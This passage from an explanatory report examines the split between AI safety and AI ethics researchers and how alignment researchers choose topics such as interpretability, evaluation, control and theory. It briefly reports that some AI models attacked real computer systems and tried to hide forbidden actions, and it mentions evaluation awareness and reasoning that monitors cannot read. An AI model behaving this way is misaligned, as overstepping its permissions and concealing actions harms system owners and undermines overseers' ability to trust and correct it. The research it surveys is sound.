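The method inflates the measured separation between safety and ethics researchers. It labels authors by their papers, and a joint paper counts towards every coauthor's score. Two people whose only papers are the same two papers will therefore always get the same label, even if their views differ. Any collaboration between the two groups must also include someone who has worked on both subjects, because a shared paper can't be purely about safety for one author and purely about ethics for another. In the network, 51% of authors have worked on both.

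A second network avoids this problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and each paper's label depends only on its own keywords. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, which is still well above chance and is the better of the two estimates.

#### The people who connect the two fields

In the example, Cal and Xia are the only connection between the groups. If Cal left, no chain of co-authors would lead from Ana or Ben to anyone in ethics. Roytburg and Miller looked for people like Cal and Xia by finding the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors. They found that 58.0% of these chains went through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, and 88.1% went through the best-connected 5%. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a small number of brokers.

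A few prolific people connect almost any two groups of AI researchers, so their role in linking ethics and safety has little to do with those two fields in particular. When the ethics and safety labels were shuffled at random among the same authors, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains between the two groups, and the top 5% were on 86.4%. Within safety research, people with mixed credentials also link universities and companies, according to *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference abstract.

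The lengths of the chains show a real but modest separation between safety and ethics researchers. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. They connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, which suggests that they form a collection of small specialities more than a united group.

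### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of general AI

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres criticise AI safety much more harshly. Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models and later founded the research institute DAIR. Torres, a philosopher, spent ten years in the movement they now criticise, much of it working on AI safety. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their joint 2024 paper on how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI.

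Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested billions in AI companies, but not why anyone founded those companies. According to Torres, the founders had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Torres thinks hardly anyone would be talking about general AI without these ideologies. DeepMind's early ties to the safety movement give this view some support.

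Gebru and Torres also trace the ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters ranked people by intelligence. Torres adds that the movement's use of "existential risk" is misleading because the term covers any outcome that would prevent a future of enhanced, space-faring successors to humanity. Someone could therefore reduce existential risk while our own species disappeared. On this view the safety community is a branch of the movement that started the race, and the sensible alternative is to build tools for specific jobs, such as diagnosing a disease.

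Other ethics researchers object mainly that concern about extinction diverts money and attention from present harms. Silva and Oduro cite an interview in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered a question about present dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was extinct. People who have already lost a job or their liberty because of a faulty algorithm can hear this as a promise of justice at some later date.

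#### Replies to the critique

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. The beliefs it covers vary a good deal, and so do those of safety researchers. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, though many thought a takeover by misaligned AI was the main threat.

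Torres also accepts that many people at AI companies reject these ideologies or don't know how close their own views are to them, and has contacts at DeepMind who are critical of the whole worldview. This limits the critique, because the founders' beliefs may explain why a company exists without explaining who works there ten years later.

The argument about eugenics is weaker as a reason to dismiss the danger that an advanced AI system would escape human control. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, which ethics researchers use to measure discrimination. An idea's origins may show whose interests its supporters overlooked, but the danger depends on how such systems behave.

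Some engineers complain that ethics researchers may be right to demand justice or inclusivity but still not explain how to change a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The disagreement is partly about remedies, since many ethics researchers want regulation, or want the people affected to take part in design, and would consider a purely technical fix inadequate.

### Whether values explain the split

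A network of co-authors would show two communities even if every AI researcher cared equally about discrimination and extinction. A sociologist who interviews benefit claimants and an engineer who studies artificial neurons would still rarely write a paper together, because they would have different skills and teachers, and reviewers who expected different kinds of evidence.

Training and methods probably explain a good part of the separation, since ethics papers are about ten times as likely as safety papers to study people. Conferences explain less, since about two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection appeared at the same general conferences as the safety papers. Most ethics papers also relied on automated measurements of models, so many ethics researchers could presumably do safety research.

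It is also hard to say how much separation is normal. Specialists usually write with other specialists, and researchers in machine translation and computer vision might show homophily of 71% without any dispute between them. Roytburg and Miller did not compare ethics and safety with another pair of fields. They have released their data, so others could make that comparison and check whether the gap remains among authors who use the same methods and publish at the same conferences. If it did, values would be a more likely explanation.

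Fear of catastrophe does not clearly determine what safety researchers publish either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. The count covers conference papers and excludes company reports and forum posts, where such work often appears, but it is still surprisingly low for a field that critics describe as obsessed with the apocalypse.

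The best evidence that values matter comes from what people say and from the few who have switched. Torres, for example, changed both views and subject. Only a few researchers in the London survey had existential risk as their main worry, so people who devote a career to it are probably unusual in more than their training. Students may choose a question because of their values, and their supervisors, methods and funders then make it hard to change.

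### Attempts to work across the line

Some academics moved into safety research because funding was available, and not all of them stayed. The FTX Future Fund closed when FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and professors who had treated its grants as ordinary funding had little reason to continue in the field.

New institutions have had mixed results. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for both groups, where Roytburg and Miller presented their study. They praised the conference but pointed out in an earlier version of the study that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

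Silva did most of the work on *Whose Safety?* during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, an organisation that covers both fields. *Whose Safety?* strongly criticises safety research, finding that none of the 2,182 abstracts it examined named Black communities. Silva and Oduro also warn against using their findings to bring research on race into the safety field on that field's existing terms. Some ethics researchers do not want to be recruited into safety research if that means accepting its priorities.

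Others have tried to redefine safety. In *Rethinking AI Safety*, Becerra Sandoval and Jing (2025) draw on the history of road safety, including the Green Book, a guide that helped Black motorists travel in the United States. They argue for safety that communities organise themselves, alongside the seat belts and traffic laws that people usually cite as models for AI. The paper appeared at FAccT, so it reached an ethics audience more directly than a safety one.

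Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think ethics and safety researchers should start with shared problems and leave their philosophical differences for later. They found that the language of ethics and safety papers has become more similar over time, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. This may reflect real convergence, or only that more researchers now use AI tools that make everyone's writing sound alike.

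Toxicity filters would be a good place for the two communities to start working together. A safety team can test whether users can trick a filter into allowing dangerous material, and an ethics team can test whether it blocks harmless messages in African American English. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that combine the two kinds of test, so that a model would have to resist attacks and treat groups fairly to score well. A team that made its filter stricter to stop attacks would then see immediately whether it also blocked more harmless messages.

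## Which alignment problems attract researchers

In AI safety, interpretability and evaluation attract the most published research, while few people work on theory. Beliefs about how AI could go wrong influence which problems researchers choose, but the current mix seems to depend more on who is hiring and which methods give results.

### How many people work on what

Four kinds of technical work come up most often:

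- Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, for instance to find out whether it knows something it has not told its users.
- Evaluation researchers test what a model can do and how it behaves, often by trying to make it misbehave.
- Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise models whose work people cannot fully check, such as having two models debate each other.
- Theorists use mathematics and philosophy to work out what it would mean for a powerful agent to be aligned, and whether it would stay that way.

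The fullest recent count of papers is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). According to its *Methodology*, the compilers collected more than 3,000 links to work published in the year to 30 November 2025, discarded irrelevant ones with a language model, and sorted the rest by hand into about 70 research agendas. They also guessed how many people worked on most agendas. The figures for evaluation come from the web edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025).

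The last column below uses the September 2025 headcount from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which puts technical safety staff at about 600 and assigns each organisation to a single topic.

| Kind of work | Papers and posts (Arb) | Staff (Arb) | Staff at specialist organisations (headcount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 | 380–930 | 122 |
| Evaluation | 183 | – | 100 |
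| Oversight | 25 | 20–80 | – |
| Theory | 65 | 14–73 | 12 |

The Arb totals are sums across agendas, so they include some papers and people more than once. They also exclude staff working on debate and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), because Arb gives no staff estimates for those two agendas.

The oversight figure depends heavily on what counts as oversight. Arb has separate entries for using current models to align later ones, for control, and for monitoring the reasoning that models write down before they answer. Counting all three as oversight would raise the figure from 25 papers to 76.

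The headcount also depends on how Anthropic's researchers are classified. It puts all 40 of the company's safety researchers under interpretability, although Arb lists 13 safety teams there and only one has that name. Without Anthropic, interpretability would have 82 people and evaluation would be the largest of the four.

None of these figures captures what may be the biggest group, the people who work on iterative alignment, which means training a model, looking at how it behaves and adjusting it. Arb estimates that more than 500 people do this "in some sense". Most are on company teams that prepare models for release, and the two entries for iterative alignment list only 18 papers. Many of these people might equally count as capabilities staff, since iterative alignment includes training on human feedback. Counting papers therefore makes alignment look more like interpretability and less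 like product development than counting people would.

Theory is small by either measure, though it used to be larger. The headcount lists ten people doing agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until 2024, and then lists the institute among non-technical organisations, with five people doing advocacy. Its leaders had come to think that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they left it altogether rather than move to a harder alignment problem.

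### How the mix of topics at MATS changed

In winter 2023–24, 52% of the final presentations at MATS featured interpretability, which took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations, featured in 37% of the talks. MATS staff thought this was too much and planned to support more work on evaluation, oversight and control. They had reason to worry about their influence because they were training about 60 people in a field they thought had about 500 technical researchers.

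Interpretability was popular with both applicants and mentors, and newcomers had an unusually clear way to start. Neel Nanda gave his prospective fellows a month of remote training and asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open interpretability problem. David Dalrymple, a mentor with a more mathematical agenda, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change with random jumps. A good programmer new to AI safety could attempt Nanda's task in a weekend but might need a year of mathematics to answer Dalrymple's question.

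By November 2025 Kidd was describing a different change at MATS, from theoretical mentors and research agendas to empirical ones. Kidd thought this explained much of what Habryka saw as a decline in the fellows. MATS considers the diversity of research when it chooses mentors, but varied experiments can still leave little room for theory. Kidd gave no figures for the change, so it is unclear how much of it came from the plan to cut back on interpretability, which is itself mostly empirical.

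Experiments also suit fellows who need something to show employers, a pressure that Ngo blamed for shallow projects. Ngo spent a three-month internship in 2017 sitting around and thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts and nothing very impressive on paper, but Ngo thinks it encouraged deeper thinking later. A recent applicant with no technical background looked for a mentor who would offer that kind of time, but found that most mentors wanted to test very specific hypotheses.

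Another commenter suggested that fellows had little time for general questions because they were competing for money to extend their projects. Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 75% of the previous cohort for a six-month extension, so this pressure might now be weak. Fellows still need jobs afterwards. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most common obstacle.

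Mentors in different areas also look for different skills. In MATS's analysis of how mentors ranked applicants in summer 2026, interpretability mentors gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors in control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Mentors who evaluate models' capabilities weighed technical skills about equally and slightly preferred applicants with lower scores for soft skills, though that preference may well be due to chance. These results come from one cohort, and MATS warns against reading too much into such findings.

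If the pattern holds, fellows would work on different problems even if they all had the same view of AI risk. A mathematician and a software engineer who were equally afraid of losing control of AI could apply to the same mentors, and the mathematician would tend to go into interpretability and the engineer into AI control research. Anyone who later compared researchers in the two fields might wrongly conclude that they disagreed about the danger.

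### What leaders of the field want more of

Senior people in AI safety would rather expand political work than technical research, according to a survey from February 2026. The respondents were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median respondent thought there was an even chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

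The organisers asked whether people who work on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from –2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The highest average, +0.78, was for the danger that people would use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Takeover by misaligned AI, the problem that most alignment research is meant to prevent, averaged –0.14.

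Respondents could also name up to three fields they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, with 15% of respondents choosing it.

These answers do not show that leaders consider alignment unimportant, since a problem can be vital and still have enough people working on it. One critic also suspected that respondents had understood the question in different ways, with some voting for more of everything and others assuming a fixed budget that forced them to cut something.

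However, respondents who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. If these expectations also influenced researchers' choice of topic, people would move into and out of alignment as their views on the speed of progress changed. But the organisers did not ask respondents to choose between interpretability, evaluation, oversight and theory, so the survey cannot show whether beliefs affect that choice.

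#### Who was in the room

The critic's main objection was that the summit's organisers invited people who broadly agreed with one another, gave them memos by prominent members of the group, polled them and then reported that leaders agreed. He guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

The organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk attracts people who worry about it, but doubted that the memos had much effect. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of steering, but it does not address who was invited.

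A second critic named several groups with their own views, including campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. This critic cared more about whether the organisers had invited the strongest opponents of the consensus from each group than about whether each group was present, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. Another commenter pointed out that AI ethics researchers were especially unlikely to attend because many of them do not expect such powerful AI soon.

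The attendees differ from AI researchers in general. Their median risk estimate was five times the 5% that AI Impacts found among published authors in 2023, although that survey's main question had no deadline. In the same survey, 70% of authors wanted society to give safety research more priority. They did not have to weigh it against lobbying or diplomacy, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

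No comparable survey has asked a wider group to rank alignment topics. The nearest equivalent is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international report published in July 2026. Its first chapter covers risk assessment, including evaluations, loss of control and secure testing facilities. The second covers how to specify, build and verify trustworthy systems. Evaluation is therefore prominent in the report, as it is in the published literature. But the report reflects what its contributors could accept together, so readers cannot tell from it how many of them would rank evaluation first.

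### Whether beliefs explain the choice of topic

Arb's descriptions of alignment agendas partly fit the idea that beliefs decide which problems people work on, with optimists improving current training methods and pessimists preparing for models that actively deceive them. Arb summarises the reasoning behind iterative alignment as "LLMs don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI". Control researchers, by contrast, assume that a model is trying to subvert its safeguards and ask how to get useful work from it anyway.

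Arb also labels many agendas by how bad a situation they are designed for, with control, debate and several kinds of theory labeled "worst-case". Four interpretability agendas, with 59 papers between them, are designed for the worst case, and two others, also with 59 papers, for an average one. People who expect very different futures can evidently use the same tools in the same field, so working on interpretability is weak evidence of how worried someone is. The labels are Arb's guesses about what each agenda implies, and a researcher may have joined an agenda without sharing its assumptions.

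#### Funders' preferences

Funders could produce the same mix if researchers chose topics based only on funding. The popular topics would then be the ones grant-makers like, and any topic with enough money would attract researchers.

There is some evidence that funders influence which alignment problems researchers work on. In the winter and spring of 2024, the MATS staff members yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in AI safety. Funders said they saw plenty of talented applicants among independent researchers, but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. MATS passes on some of these preferences. The number of fellows it could afford in winter 2023–24 depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for its mentors, and the mentors determined the topics.

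However, funding does not always attract researchers. Four funders on Arb's list, including the UK AI Security Institute, support the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI, but only three people work on it. Interpretability, by contrast, has few grants but many researchers on company salaries, so employers' preferences may matter more than grant-makers'.

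#### Access to models

Outsiders usually cannot study a company's unreleased models or usage records. If access determined which problems researchers work on, research that needs those models or records would happen inside companies, and outsiders would choose topics they could study with public models or without any model.

The evidence fits the first half of this prediction well. Companies employ most of the people who do iterative alignment and fund most of the work on safeguards that block dangerous requests. Arb lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders of research on monitoring models' written reasoning.

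Interpretability depends less on companies because researchers can practise it on small models whose weights anyone can download. That helps explain why two-thirds of the people in the headcount's interpretability organisations work outside Anthropic. All the specialist evaluators in the headcount also work outside frontier companies, half of them at the UK AI Security Institute. But access cannot explain why so few researchers work on theory. Theorists don't need a model, so theory should attract many of the people shut out by the companies.

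#### Ease of publishing

Researchers may prefer topics that quickly yield a paper, which would help explain the size of the theory field. For example, a researcher can try a new attack on a current model, record how often it works and write up the result within weeks. Arb lists 57 papers on such attacks, more than for any other agenda in evaluation or interpretability.

Theorists do not necessarily write less than empirical researchers. Leaving out agent foundations, Arb's figures imply 0.8 to 3.9 papers or posts a year for each theorist, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for each interpretability researcher. The staff estimates are rough, but the ranges do not overlap. Much of the theorists' output is forum posts, which may help little in a job application. Empirical work may therefore attract researchers more because employers recognise the results than because the results are quick to write up.

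The way Arb's counts were compiled also biases them toward this explanation. The compilers acknowledge that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. The counts omit research that has produced only conversations and discarded drafts, however many people are doing it.

#### Tractability

Researchers may also go where progress seems possible. If so, they would leave a method that disappoints even if their values and colleagues stayed the same. Sparse coding, the largest agenda in *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, with 44 papers, is an example. Its users break a model's internal activity down into thousands of simpler components, hoping each will correspond to a concept such as deception. According to *The Story So Far*, an outsider's guide to the subject, attempts to use these components for practical tasks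 such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods, and researchers gave up hope of finding one technique that would do everything.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now tries to solve specific safety problems that suit its skills, and measures progress by experiment. Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that an important influence was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to notice that it is being tested).

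Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete explanation proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

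Changes in the models also mattered. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. The company also needed to explain why its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Interpretability researchers can look for what a model was "thinking" when it did these things.

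This is strong evidence against a simple theory of sorting, because an established team moved to different problems without first being replaced by people with different values. The team had reasons to move besides tractability. Its employer needs monitors for its own models, and the team has access to those models, both of which favored the move. Its members may also have changed their minds about how much time remains, but that change would have happened on the job and had nothing to do with who joined.

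### The drift towards easy problems

John Wentworth, who works on a theory of how minds form concepts, takes a much less favourable view of such moves. In late 2024 he compared alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his account, newcomers often start with a problem they think humanity must solve to survive. They make no visible progress, find this painful and switch to something easier. Funders and the next newcomers then see the easier work succeeding, so it attracts more money and people.

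The argument implies that researchers' topics can be a poor guide to what they believed when they started. Suppose 100 people start on the hardest problem because they think it matters most, and each year a third of those still working on it switch to easier problems. After three years, about 30 are left. A survey would then find about 70 people on easier problems, many of whom might have found good reasons to think their new work was more important.

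Wentworth is a theorist, so the argument favours his own kind of research, but it fits Ngo's complaint and the priorities of the funders in the 2024 interviews. It also fits the fact that the interpretability teams gave up the more ambitious of their two goals.

The DeepMind team's approach suggests a reply to Wentworth, although the team did not write it as one. Researchers who cannot test their ideas may spend years on a mistake without finding out, so it makes sense to prefer problems where experiments can prove them wrong. One better idea may also do more for a problem that everyone has failed to solve than 50 more people would. One person in the 2024 interviews said there were already many "idea guys" without very good ideas.

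Easier problems can also be urgent. Anthropic needed to know why a model broke into someone's computer, and working that out is more tractable than explaining every computation in the model. The disagreement therefore depends on whether methods that work on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. If they do, the drift toward easier problems is ordinary scientific progress. Otherwise, the field could publish more every year without getting closer to solving the problem Wentworth cares about.

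MATS could ask fellows every year to repeat the risk ranking from their application and to say what they are working on. The answers would show whether fellows changed topic first and beliefs afterwards.

### What changes when AI agents run the experiments

Employers have so far favoured researchers who are good at experiments. The 2024 interviewers called them "iterators", as distinct from "connectors", who develop new ideas about what to study. Safety teams at frontier companies had a long list of experiments and wanted iterators to run them. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's vision and had little use for a second connector. Universities valued connectors more, especially those who could relate current models to older ideas about AI.

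AI agents that can run routine experiments could reverse this preference. Kidd expects them to replace or assist many iterators. Connectors may then become more valuable, because agents would make it easy to test ideas that used to go untested. But connectors may be hard to find. The interviewers thought that becoming a connector took years of reading and argument with little to show along the way, and few employers had wanted to pay for that.

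Faster experiments could also make the drift worse. Suppose an empirical project takes one month of thought and eleven months of experiments, while a theoretical project takes eleven months of thought and one of experiments. If agents cut the time for experiments by 90%, the empirical project takes about two months and the theoretical one still takes about eleven. A researcher whose career depends on publications would then have even more reason to choose the empirical project, at least until employers became less impressed by papers that an agent had mostly produced.

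Agents might eventually do the difficult thinking as well. People at the February 2026 summit disagreed about whether automating alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope. If it works, the number of people who choose each problem will matter less than which problems they give to the agents. The researchers making that decision will mostly be those whom today's employers and fellowships selected for their skill at experiments.
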